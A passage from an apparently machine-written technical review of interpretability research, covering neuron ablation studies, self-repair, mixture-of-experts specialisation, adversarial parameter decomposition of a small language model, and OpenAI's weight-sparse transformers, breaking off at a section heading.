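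The matrices for languages and code show this pattern. The average rise in loss on the diagonal was 1.82, 2.19 and 3.37 nats in the three models, from smallest to largest, and the average off the diagonal was within 0.06 nats of zero. (A nat is the unit of loss calculated with natural logarithms.) Disabling the Chinese neurons in Mistral-7B had the largest effect, raising the loss by 8.58 nats on Chinese text and by 0.013 nats on English text. A rise of 8.58 nats means that the model gives the correct next piece of text a probability about 5,300 times lower on average. The Spanish and Chinese neurons were mostly in the last layers, so some of this damage may be to the model's ability to write the language rather than to understand it.

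Two other figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The paper gives ratios of diagonal to off-diagonal damage of up to 595 to 1, but such a ratio can be almost any size when the denominator is close to zero. It also reports that the sets of neurons for different languages hardly overlap, but a neuron's shares add up to 100 per cent, so few neurons can rank near the top for two domains. The sets for academic subjects hardly overlapped either, with a maximum overlap of 1.6 per cent.

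### Is the subject matrix flat?

The damage matrices for academic subjects have a weak diagonal on average, although the paper describes them as flat. Mean damage was 0.121 to 0.181 on the diagonal and 0.031 to 0.076 off it. If these numbers are fractions of all questions, as they appear to be, disabling a subject's neurons lowered the score on that subject by 12 to 18 percentage points and on the others by 3 to 8 points. Disabling one of the four sets, for elementary science, lowered scores on every subject.

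The paper also reports that the diagonal mean was at most 2.4 times the off-diagonal mean in any model, which is inconsistent with the reported ranges. Under those ranges, the model with an off-diagonal mean of 0.031 must have a diagonal mean of at least 0.121, a ratio of at least 3.9.

These numbers are not very different from Han and colleagues' result for physical reasoning, a loss of 16.0 points within the domain and 4.1 points outside it, which they count as evidence of modularity. The two teams disabled different numbers of neurons in different ways, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the teams disagree partly about whether to call a moderate degree of separation modularity.

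### Code neurons and mathematics

Armstrong and colleagues also tested the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems written in English. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved.

| Neurons set to zero | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random set | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
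| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

Disabling the code neurons lowered accuracy by 16 to 24 percentage points more than disabling a random set. The experiment used only 150 problems and one random set per model, so differences of a few points mean little. Disabling the random set even raised Qwen's accuracy by 5.3 points. But the effect of the code neurons is too large to dismiss as chance, and it fits Han and colleagues' finding that tasks involving mathematics and code share many neurons.

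This is an example of entanglement, a coupling between capabilities in which changing one changes another. A developer who disabled these neurons to stop a model from writing malicious software would also remove much of its mathematical ability. The damage matrix for languages and code doesn't show this loss because it has no column for mathematics. A clean diagonal shows only that the disabled neurons matter little for the other domains chosen for the test.

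In Llama-3.2-3B, disabling the Chinese neurons lowered the score by 10 points more than disabling the random set did. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that this model saw more mathematics in Chinese during training, but they did not check the training data.

The paper similarly attributes its main result to the training data. Chinese text and Python programs have few tokens (words or pieces of words) in common, so training on one changes parameters that the other hardly uses. Biology and physics questions share most of their English vocabulary, so training on either changes the same parameters. The paper concludes that specialised neurons form "where and only where" the training data was separate at the level of tokens.

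The explanation is plausible, but Armstrong and colleagues did not train any models to test it. Their evidence comes from three finished models whose training data differs in unknown ways. The same problem affects their claim that larger models have more important language neurons, since the three models come from different companies. To test the explanation, they could train one network on two subjects in ordinary English and another on the same subjects with one subject's vocabulary replaced by invented words. If they are right, only the second network should develop separate neurons for the subjects. Developers can also impose a separation directly, by assigning training data with a given label to a chosen module.

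The word "only" is the weakest part of the claim, because Han and colleagues' physical and social tasks are both in everyday English, yet the top neurons for the two kinds of task still differ.

### How both results can hold

Academic subjects overlap in the kinds of computation they require. A chemistry question and an economics question, for example, may both require recall, arithmetic and careful reading. A model could easily have separate neurons for arithmetic and for judging emotions without having any specialised for chemistry. Han and colleagues divided their tasks by kind of reasoning rather than by academic subject.

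The measures can also disagree about the same neuron. Suppose a neuron has an average activation of 3 in all four domains. Its share is 25 per cent in each, so Armstrong and colleagues would find no selectivity. Suppose also that on arithmetic prompts its activation is 3.2 for one answer and 2.8 for the other, and that its gradient is 2. Its attribution is then 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. If its activation is the same for both prompts in every other task, its attribution there is zero, and the neuron is completely specialised in arithmetic by Han and colleagues' measure.

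The inputs also contribute to this difference. Both prompts in a pair require the model to read English and recognise the type of problem, so subtracting one activation from the other cancels much of this shared processing. Armstrong and colleagues averaged activations over whole passages or questions, where shared processing probably accounts for most of the activity.

Model size may also contribute to the disagreement. Han and colleagues' smallest model has more than three times as many parameters as Armstrong and colleagues' largest. Applying both measures to the same models would show how much size contributes, but neither team did this.

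The results on academic subjects are probably more relevant to safety. The knowledge developers most want to remove, such as how to make a virus more dangerous, is much more like a branch of biology than a language or a type of reasoning. Armstrong and colleagues found the least separation for this kind of knowledge, although their four groups were too broad to rule out separate neurons for a narrow topic.

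### Self-repair

Both studies rely on ablation, but a network can partly compensate for an ablation. This self-repair occurs in GPT-2 small, where backup heads supply a name when the main heads are missing. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, also found it in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model. They gave the model prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a named player plays, and replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the right answer. Some late blocks of neurons, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

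Earlier researchers suspected that networks learn such backups from dropout, but DeepMind trained this model without it, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from several models and tested them on ordinary text instead of a narrow set of facts. They compared two quantities. A head's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the score of the correct next token. The total change is how much that score moves when they replace the head's output with its output on unrelated text. Self-repair is the difference:

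self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

Some of the repair comes from rescaling rather than from backups. Before a model produces its output, it rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a useful head tends to shrink the stream, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains, including the contributions of other parts that favour the right answer. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this could make up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, although they treat the figure as rough. Setting a head to zero can change the stream's size especially strongly.

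*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that an intact network has a fixed capacity to compensate, and that different ablation methods draw on different amounts of it. On this view, setting a part to zero, to its average or to a value from another prompt gives different doses of the same treatment, so damage figures from different methods can't be compared without knowing the doses.

Because of self-repair, a small entry in a damage matrix may mean either that the model does not use those neurons for that domain or that it uses them but can compensate when they are removed. The distinction matters little for judging whether removing the neurons is harmless, but it matters a great deal for explaining the model or eliminating a capability, since a backup may restore that capability.

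Attribution patching still misses dormant backups, because it scores single neurons in the intact network. Gong and colleagues recommend removing the main circuit and then measuring the remaining parts again to reveal the backups. Neither of the August studies did this, so their results can't show whether a second search would find more neurons for the same capability.

### Routing in mixture-of-experts models

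In the models discussed so far, any specialisation had to develop without help from the design. Many large language models now use a design called mixture of experts, which has divisions built in. It replaces a block of neurons with a number of separate blocks called experts. For each token, a small network called the router gives every expert a score, and only the few with the highest scores run. If E_i(x) is the output of expert i for input x, and g_i is the weight the router gives it, the output of the layer is

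y = g_1 E_1(x) + g_2 E_2(x) + … + g_N E_N(x),

where g_i is zero for every expert that the router didn't choose. Mixtral-8x7B runs a quarter of its experts for each token, and Qwen3-30B-A3B runs about 6 per cent.

Developers adopted this design mainly for its efficiency, since a model can have many parameters and use only some of them for each token. Despite the name, the design doesn't require each expert to specialise in a subject. All the experts in a layer also read from and write to the same residual stream, so they are far from isolated.

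Researchers have disagreed about what experts specialise in. Some found experts for broad subjects, while others found that the router mostly responds to particular tokens or to grammar. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue for a view in between, that experts perform narrow tasks such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. They had one language model describe hundreds of experts from text that strongly activated each one, and another model test the descriptions on new text.

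Herbst and colleagues also found that single neurons inside experts were easier to interpret than neurons in ordinary models. They trained classifiers to detect 58 concepts from the activation of one neuron, and the classifiers did better on neurons from experts. The comparison somewhat favours experts, because the team picked the best expert for each concept as well as the best layer, and used only tokens that the router had sent to that expert. The classifiers test only what information can be read from a neuron, so the result doesn't show the effect of removing an expert.

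Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked at how specialised neurons are distributed among experts in six models, using nine groups of text that covered chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. They scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, which depends on the router's weight for the neuron's expert, the neuron's activation and the size of its outgoing weights. For each group of text, they kept the highest-scoring 6.25 per cent of neurons in each layer.

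Two separate samples from the same group shared 58 to 74 per cent of their top neurons, compared with 15 to 24 per cent for samples from different groups and about 6 per cent expected for random sets. These percentages divide the number of shared neurons by the size of one set, which gives higher values than Han and colleagues' measure. On this scale, their 12.9 per cent would be about 23 per cent.

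The format of a task also affected which neurons ranked highest. When Zhou and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions with free writing on the same kind of content, the top neurons overlapped by 35 per cent, against 61 to 67 per cent for two samples in the same format. Seven of Han and colleagues' physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples, so some of the overlap among them may come from the template.

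Zhou and colleagues found that specialised neurons, those that ranked highly for only one group of text, were concentrated in certain experts but not confined to them. Experts in which a group's neurons were unusually common made up 13 to 23 per cent of all experts and held 66 to 83 per cent of that group's neurons. The router also favoured these experts for that kind of text, by 4 to 26 percentage points. But the same experts held neurons for other kinds of text too. This partial specialisation would explain why some researchers found subject specialists and others did not.

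The share of experts that specialise in one language varies between models. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared how strongly the router favours each expert on Hebrew and on English text. In a Qwen model, 56.2 per cent of experts showed a measurable bias towards one of the two languages, but only about a quarter did in a Nemotron model.

Specialisation also changes during training in ways that are not always visible in expert-level statistics. Zhou and colleagues compared successive snapshots of models from three families and found that neurons kept changing in importance during the main training run, while the ranking of experts was comparatively stable. During the later instruction-following training, the ranking of neurons hardly changed between snapshots.

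Switching off experts is therefore a convenient but imprecise way to remove a specialisation. Disabling all the experts that lean towards medicine, for example, would also remove neurons for other subjects and, judging by the averages across groups, would leave between a sixth and a third of the neurons specific to medicine in place. Because specialisation doesn't follow the boundaries of experts, and one neuron can serve several functions, some researchers divide a model's weights into other kinds of components.

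## Splitting a language model's parameters into components

Parameter decomposition looks for better ways to divide a network's weights than by neuron or expert. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a whole but very small language model. The paper's method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), rewrites each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces and trains a second network to predict which pieces the model needs at each token.

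### Rank-one pieces

A weight matrix W turns a vector of activations x into a new vector Wx. The simplest matrices have rank one, which means that they read one direction, v, and write one direction, u. Such a matrix can be written as uvᵀ. It takes the inner product of v and x and outputs that multiple of u. With v = (1, 1), u = (2, 0) and x = (3, 1), the inner product is 4 and the output is (8, 0).

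A read direction can combine several neurons. In the earlier example with two neurons, a piece that reads along (1, 1) responds only to n1 + n2, and one that reads along (1, −1) responds only to n1 − n2. VPD also allows more pieces than a matrix has rows or columns, so it can in principle separate features in superposition.

Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices in more than one way. For example, a matrix that passes two activations through unchanged can be split into one piece per neuron or one piece per quantity the activations represent, and the pieces sum exactly to the original matrix either way. VPD therefore needs further requirements to choose between them.

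### Four requirements

The pieces must add up to the original weights. VPD keeps track of what they miss in a remainder,

Δ = W − (u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …),

and one loss term penalises the average squared entry of Δ.

The model should need as few pieces as possible for any one input. Each piece has a causal importance, g, at each token, where 0 means that removing the piece, wholly or partly, should leave the output unchanged, and 1 means that the model needs the piece. The second network predicts these values from the model's activations. The loss term sums gᵖ over all pieces and averages the result over tokens. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. At p = 2, an importance of 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to the sum, but at p = 0.4 it adds 0.16, so training pushes small values to zero.

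The pieces must also be mechanistically faithful. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the computation the network actually performs, not just its output. VPD tests this by removing supposedly unneeded pieces in many combinations, and two loss terms penalise any change in the output.

Finally, each piece should be simple. Having rank one helps, but a rank-one piece can still serve two unrelated purposes on different texts. The minimality penalty is the same for one piece needed at 1,000 tokens as for two pieces needed at 500 tokens each, so it gives no reason to split such a piece. A fifth loss term therefore adds a penalty of roughly s × log₂(1 + s) for each piece, where s is the number of tokens in the batch at which the piece is needed. This penalty is about 9,970 for the single piece and about 8,970 in total for the two pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues still saw signs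 of pieces with two purposes, one for inputs that point along the read direction and one for inputs that point against it.

Training minimises a weighted sum of the five terms. It adjusts the pieces and the importance network, while the language model's own weights stay fixed.

### Pieces that cancel

Two active pieces can look unused if their effects cancel. Suppose piece A adds 1 to the score of some next token, piece B subtracts 1, and the rest of the model contributes 5. The intact score is 5 + 1 − 1 = 5. Removing both pieces also gives 5, so a test that removes all the supposedly unused pieces together would count A and B as unused. But removing A alone gives 4, and removing B alone gives 6. If damage is the distance from 5, the interaction effect is 0 − 1 − 1 = −2.

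VPD instead requires the output to survive every combination of partial removals. Each piece runs at a strength of

m = g + (1 − g) × r,

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always runs at full strength, while a piece with an importance of 0 can have any strength. If A and B both have an importance of 0, the score changes by r(A) − r(B), which is zero only when the two strengths match. Training can avoid this penalty only by giving the pieces some importance or by finding a different split.

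Nobody can check every combination, so VPD samples them in two ways. The first draws each r at random. The second is adversarial and uses an optimiser to repeatedly adjust all the r values in the direction that most increases the change in the output. For the single pair, the average squared error under random strengths is 1/6, and the worst case is 1. With 100 independent pairs, random strengths typically shift the score by about 4, but the worst choice keeps every A, removes every B, and shifts it by 100. Random removals can therefore have little effect on the output even when another combination would change it a lot.

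The strict test also rules out a decomposition that only memorises. Such a decomposition could have one made-up piece for each training text, built to reproduce the model's output on that text, plus a last piece that makes them all sum to the model's parameters. Keeping only the piece for the current text would reproduce the output perfectly, although the pieces have nothing to do with how the model works. But when the other pieces run at partial strength, they interfere and change the output. For the same reason, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that explanations of single texts can add up to an explanation of the model only if the decomposition passes such tests.

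Complete robustness would be an unreasonable requirement, however, because in a network with superposition, many inactive features make tiny positive and negative contributions that normally cancel. An unrestricted optimiser could keep the positive ones and remove the negative ones. The evaluation applies the same choice of r to every text in a batch to stop the optimiser from exploiting this noise in a single text.

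### From APD to VPD

Dan Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in 2025. Each APD component has a full-size copy of every weight matrix, so it takes as much memory as the whole model. Later that year, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) introduced stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which replaced these components with rank-one pieces that each belong to one matrix. They reasoned that most components probably occupy only a few layers, and that pieces that tend to be active together could be grouped afterwards. SPD already had the importance network and the random partial removals, but they tried it mainly on toy models.

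In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Riggs (2025) applied SPD to a toy transformer that continues repeated patterns and to one layer of GPT-2 small. They trained on the output with pieces randomly removed, and also with every piece scaled by its importance. Adding the scaled version helped training converge. Bushnaq and colleagues warn against relying on the scaled version and use it only as a check, because training can make its score almost perfect without capturing any more of the model's computation.

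VPD mainly adds an adversarial test and a penalty for frequent use. Without the adversarial term in training, the optimiser could find supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal made the output worse than random.

### A model in ten thousand pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on the Pile, a large public collection of text. They decomposed its 24 attention and neuron matrices, but not the table that converts tokens to vectors and back, which holds more than half of the parameters.

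Of the 38,912 pieces available, 9,972 stayed alive, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. The model needed an average of 205 of these live pieces at each token, or 2.1 per cent. A standard decomposition would use 18,432 pieces on every token, because each of the 24 matrices has a rank of 768. The figure of 205 depends on how heavily training penalises importance, so the model's output is a better test than the count of whether the other pieces are really unneeded. The table gives the model's loss with different pieces left on. The last column shows what share of the original training run the model had taken to reach the same loss.

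| Pieces left on (remainder Δ removed) | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed pieces, with the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each piece at a strength equal to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
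| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Removing the pieces with an importance of 0 raises the loss from 2.72 to 2.94, which means that the model gives the correct next token about 20 per cent less probability on average. Leaving the same pieces on at random strengths raises the loss less than removing them, so together they contribute something useful. The increase looks large in the compute column because models improve very slowly late in training, so a rise of only 0.01 is equivalent to losing 17.6 per cent of the compute.

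The adversarial results are much worse. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the divergence between the model's predictions before and after pieces were removed, where 0 means identical predictions. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so the removals found in 160 steps damage the predictions far more than replacing the model with uniform guessing would.

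Noise in superposition is a weak explanation for this result, because the optimiser had to use the same choice of r for all 128 texts in the batch. This rule was meant to expose systematic faults and prevent tuning to single texts. The optimiser might still have tuned r to those 128 texts as a group. Applying the same removals to new texts would show whether it did, but Bushnaq and colleagues do not report doing so.

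### Six pieces or 150

The adversarial test can also check a circuit. In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the fewest components that would still predict "her" with everything else removed. Six were enough, and they raised the probability to 0.895. Four of them carry the information that a princess is female to the position of "lost", and the other two detect the verb and make a pronoun more likely.

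The six pieces can produce "her", but an adversarial choice of strengths for the other pieces reduced its probability to less than 0.0005, because the six cannot suppress the parts of the model that favour other words. When the search for a circuit included adversarial removals, it kept 150 pieces, and the probability of "her" under attack was 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the work on finding circuits by removing parts, and pruned circuits are still disputed.

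One of their examples gives an interaction effect. Given "< u , v", the model predicts the closing bracket ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing one piece lowers this to 0.158, removing another lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. As rises in loss, these are 1.24, 0.81 and 2.48 nats, so

I = 2.48 − 1.24 − 0.81 = +0.43.

Each piece partly makes up for the loss of the other. The model still predicted some closing bracket after losing both, which suggests that the two pieces mainly determine the kind of bracket.

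### Comparison with transcoders

A transcoder is a separate network trained to reproduce the output of a block of neurons with only a few of its own features active at a time. It is usually much wider than the block it replaces. A cross-layer transcoder has features that write to several layers. Transcoders give researchers readable features, but they can learn to compute the same output in a different way from the original block. Parameter components are pieces of the original weights and always run inside the original architecture, which limits how far their computation can depart from the original.

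Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four blocks of neurons at once and compared the rise in loss for a given number of active features or pieces. VPD raised the loss less than both kinds of transcoder with all three ways of counting them. But VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally train on the output of each layer. When they trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD's general advantage disappeared. The best transcoders with 16 active features per layer raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

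These transcoders depended heavily on how they were trained. Some were trained with each layer receiving the original model's activations, and others with each layer receiving the slightly wrong output of earlier transcoders. The first kind raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 under the second condition, and the second kind raised it by 1.6 to 2.2 under the first. VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in every condition. A transcoder can evidently learn to correct the errors of earlier transcoders, so it no longer imitates its own block. In this report's terms, the replacements became coupled to one another, even though each had its own layer.

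VPD pieces and transcoder features were about equally easy to interpret. The team tested this by giving a language model texts that activated one piece or feature, along with one text that did not, and asking it to pick out the odd one. Once the team ignored importances below 0.1, VPD pieces scored about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer and better than those trained on the final output.

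### Attention pieces that span several heads

VPD decomposes attention matrices the same way it does neuron matrices, and a piece can have weight in several heads. Queries and keys determine which earlier tokens a position attends to. In the second layer, which has six heads, Bushnaq and colleagues found no query or key piece confined to a single head. Weights spread across heads are only weak evidence of a shared computation, so the researchers also tested the effect of removing pieces.

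One query piece, needed at 96.7 per cent of tokens, and one key piece, needed at 99.8 per cent, together direct attention to recent tokens. Removing the query piece sharply reduced this attention in every head that had shown it, while removing other query pieces made no visible difference. Researchers would usually call the head that attends most to the previous token the previous-token head. Disabling that head would leave part of the behaviour intact in other heads. It would also damage the head's other functions, since only about 60 per cent of its attention goes to the previous token.

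Other pieces are more selective. One query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and matters mostly when "it" or "there" came earlier, as in "there is a problem". Most of its weight is in two attention heads. The piece is rather crude and sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence.

Single heads may therefore be the wrong units for some behaviours, although most of the ablation experiments on GPT-2 small used them as the parts. However, these examples come from the layer where VPD worked least well. That layer had only 848 live pieces, compared with 1,943 to 3,709 in the other layers, and Bushnaq and colleagues describe its decomposition as "somewhat pathological".

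### Editing one piece by hand

If a component has one clear function, changing it should change that function and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for components involved in predicting emoticons such as ":)". In one matrix, they found six that respond to the first character of an emoticon but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They kept the read direction of one of these components and replaced its write direction with the direction that makes the model predict "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

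Bushnaq and colleagues compared the hand edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small low-rank addition to the weights. A LoRA trained on 947 examples caused fewer unwanted changes than the hand edit for a given probability of "o", both near the emoticons and in other text. One trained on only 10 examples did better than the hand edit near the emoticons but worse in other text. The hand edit needed no training examples, but finding the piece to edit had required the whole decomposition. The researchers chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to them, so the result doesn't show how often such an edit would work.

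For safety, removing a capability matters more than redirecting one. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that someone might erase a model's knowledge of biology by removing the pieces that matter only in biological texts, but they did not try it. If the decomposition were sound, the model should behave the same on other texts, where those pieces don't matter. It is less clear whether the knowledge of biology would stay erased. VPD's tests never remove a piece with an importance of 1, so they can miss the dormant backups that cause self-repair, which can have an importance of 0.

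### Does the model have separable parts?

Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network does not use all of its mechanisms on every input. They write that a network could not otherwise be split into separate functional units. VPD rewards decompositions that use few pieces at a time, so finding few pieces in use is weak evidence for the assumption. Other results could have contradicted it more clearly.

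Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of components available to VPD from half to four times the usual number, and between 6,500 and 7,000 stayed alive each time, which in this test meant being active at least once per million tokens. Something about the model apparently limits how many components the method can use. This result favors VPD, because if the components were arbitrary, the method might have split the model ever more finely when given more of them, as happens with transcoders.

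A related comparison is less convincing. The paper counts two pieces from different runs as a match if their write directions have a cosine similarity above 0.5, where 1 means identical directions. Only 2.7 per cent of pieces in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest, while 57 per cent of features in a small transcoder had more than one match in a larger one. The paper takes this as evidence that transcoders split features and VPD does not. But VPD pieces rarely match across runs at all, so the VPD figure would be low even if splitting were common.

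Repeated runs of VPD with different random starting points produced components that matched poorly. The best match for a component's write direction had an average similarity of only 0.48. For whole components, with the read and write directions combined, it was 0.28, up from 0.01 before training. Transcoders trained layer by layer reached 0.81 for one layer at a time and 0.61 across layers. If the model had one correct set of components, repeated runs should come much closer to it. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. That is possible, but then a component that an inspector certified as harmless might not appear in the next run.

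The collapse after 160 adversarial steps is the most direct evidence against separable parts, at least for this decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues did not specify in advance what level of robustness would count as failure. They suggest that a decomposition should withstand the removals a user is realistically going to make. That standard is sensible for editing but weaker for oversight, because an inspector may be worried about a rare combination of conditions.

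They also report no control that runs VPD on an untrained network or one with shuffled weights. Filan and colleagues used this kind of control for clusters. If VPD could split a shuffled network into equally few pieces with an equally small increase in loss, the pieces it finds in the trained model would be weak evidence of what that model had learned.

A piece is smaller than a module, and the nearest equivalent of a module is a group of pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues grouped pieces that tend to be needed at the same token, but they did not tune the procedure carefully and seldom used the groups. This grouping misses pieces that work together at different tokens, such as a query and the key it matches. A rough measure of how strongly pieces interact through shared neurons showed many interactions inside groups, plus a few pieces that interact with almost all the others. We would expect this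 pattern in a nearly decomposable system, but the measure does not show how much those interactions affect the output.

### Larger models

The smallest model in Han and colleagues' study of specialised neurons is roughly 360 times the size of this one. Bushnaq and colleagues see no obstacle in principle to applying the method to larger models, and it works on any architecture built from weight matrices. But they expect larger models to need a better adversarial optimiser and a larger importance network, and deeper ones may need more adversarial steps. Several settings also need tuning for each new model.

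Training the importance network took about twice as much computation as training the language model it analyses, assuming computation is proportional to parameters times tokens. The importance network's listed dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model has. It trained on about 13 billion tokens, compared with 52 billion for the language model. This estimate excludes the repeated runs of the language model with pieces removed. It is unknown whether the ratio would hold for a large model.

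The quality of the components may also change with scale. The team found cleaner components in a two-layer model trained only on simple stories, although it is unclear whether the smaller model or the narrower text made the difference. They suggest decomposing a model only on the texts relevant to a particular question, which might make the method practical sooner. An inspector interested in virology, for instance, could look for the components the model uses to process virology texts and leave the rest of the model whole.

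## Language models trained with few connections

Parameter decomposition looks for simple pieces in a finished network. A developer can instead train a network with so few connections that its circuits should be easy to follow. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tries this with small transformers that write Python code. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron therefore reads from and writes to only a few channels (individual numbers) of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons. Unlike the clusterability loss, this method does not require the developer to set the boundaries between parts in advance.

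### Training and pruning

After every training step, Gao and colleagues keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if a later step makes it large enough to keep. The number of weights they keep falls gradually during the first half of training. They also allow only about a quarter of the activations at each point in the model to be nonzero.

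They then wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two continuations of some code. To find the circuit for a task, they give every node an on-off switch. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a block reads or writes one channel of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A node that is off stays frozen at its average activation over the training data. With the model's weights fixed, an optimiser adjusts the switches to minimise

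task loss + c × (number of nodes left on),

where c sets the price of a node. The search aims for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer. The same switches apply to every prompt and every token, so a circuit has to work for the whole task and not just for one sentence.

### How the model closes a string

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works in two steps.

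Two neurons in the first block matter. One is positive on an opening quotation mark of either kind, so it indicates where the string starts. The other is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one, so it records which kind it is.

The queries and keys of a later attention head determine which positions it attends to, and the head outputs a weighted average of the values at those positions. The first neuron supplies the key and the second supplies the value. The query is nearly constant, so the head always attends to the opening mark and copies its type. The model closes the quotation with a double mark if the head's output is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

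Gao and colleagues used ordinary code to test the claim about the query. The loss rose by 0.000026 nats per token when they fixed the query at a constant and by 0.000147 when they set it to zero, so the constant accounts for most of the query's effect on the loss.

The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, which is unusually little coupling for part of a language model. The circuit uses 9 of these edges. The other 32 could serve other roles, and some of the circuit's nodes respond to unrelated things in ordinary code.

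A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. But the same number of brackets gives a lower average in a longer text. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 50 tokens they give 0.04, which is less than a single bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets. Both the circuit and the complete model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. An explanation that predicts new errors in the complete model is more convincing than one that only reproduces the task.

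However, the bracket circuit is less isolated. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the team doubts that anyone could trace it without examples of the task. The team chose three circuits that seemed simple and spent about a day interpreting each by hand.

### Sixteen times smaller, at a price

Circuits in a sparse model had, on average across the tasks, about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with a comparable loss on ordinary code. When Gao and colleagues removed the circuit for a task and left the rest of the model running, performance on that task collapsed.

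Counting edges favours the sparse model, since each of its nodes has few edges. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) deleted 70 or 90 per cent of the weights of trained image classifiers, retrained what was left, and extracted a circuit for each of 100 classes. These circuits had about three and nine times fewer weights, respectively, than the dense model's circuits, but slightly more nodes. The dense model's circuits contained 15 per cent of all nodes on average, and the sparse models' circuits contained 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more. Deleting weights from a finished model is different from training a sparse one, so the result does not refute the sixteenfold figure, but it does mean that counting edges is not enough.

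With the total number of parameters fixed, making a model sparser shrank its circuits but also made it less capable, with a higher loss. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights both lowered the loss and shrank the circuits. Longer training lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. The team has not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

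Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on solid blocks, but only about 60 trillion on everything else. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and hope instead to reach the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020.

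### Bridges to a dense model

A sparse model would be more useful if it could explain an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with bridges that translate activations between it and a dense model in both directions. There is a bridge before every attention layer and every block of neurons. One part of the training loss penalises inaccurate translations. Another part penalises differences from the dense model's prediction when activations from the first layers of one model are translated and passed through the remaining layers of the other.

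They tested the bridges on a pair of four-layer models. In the sparse model, they changed the channel that records the type of quotation mark from double to single. They translated this change and applied it to the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model treat "return True" as "while True", had a weaker effect. Each edit shows that the dense model contains a direction that controls the behaviour, but not that it computes that direction in the same way as the sparse model.

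### A circuit for a nonsense task

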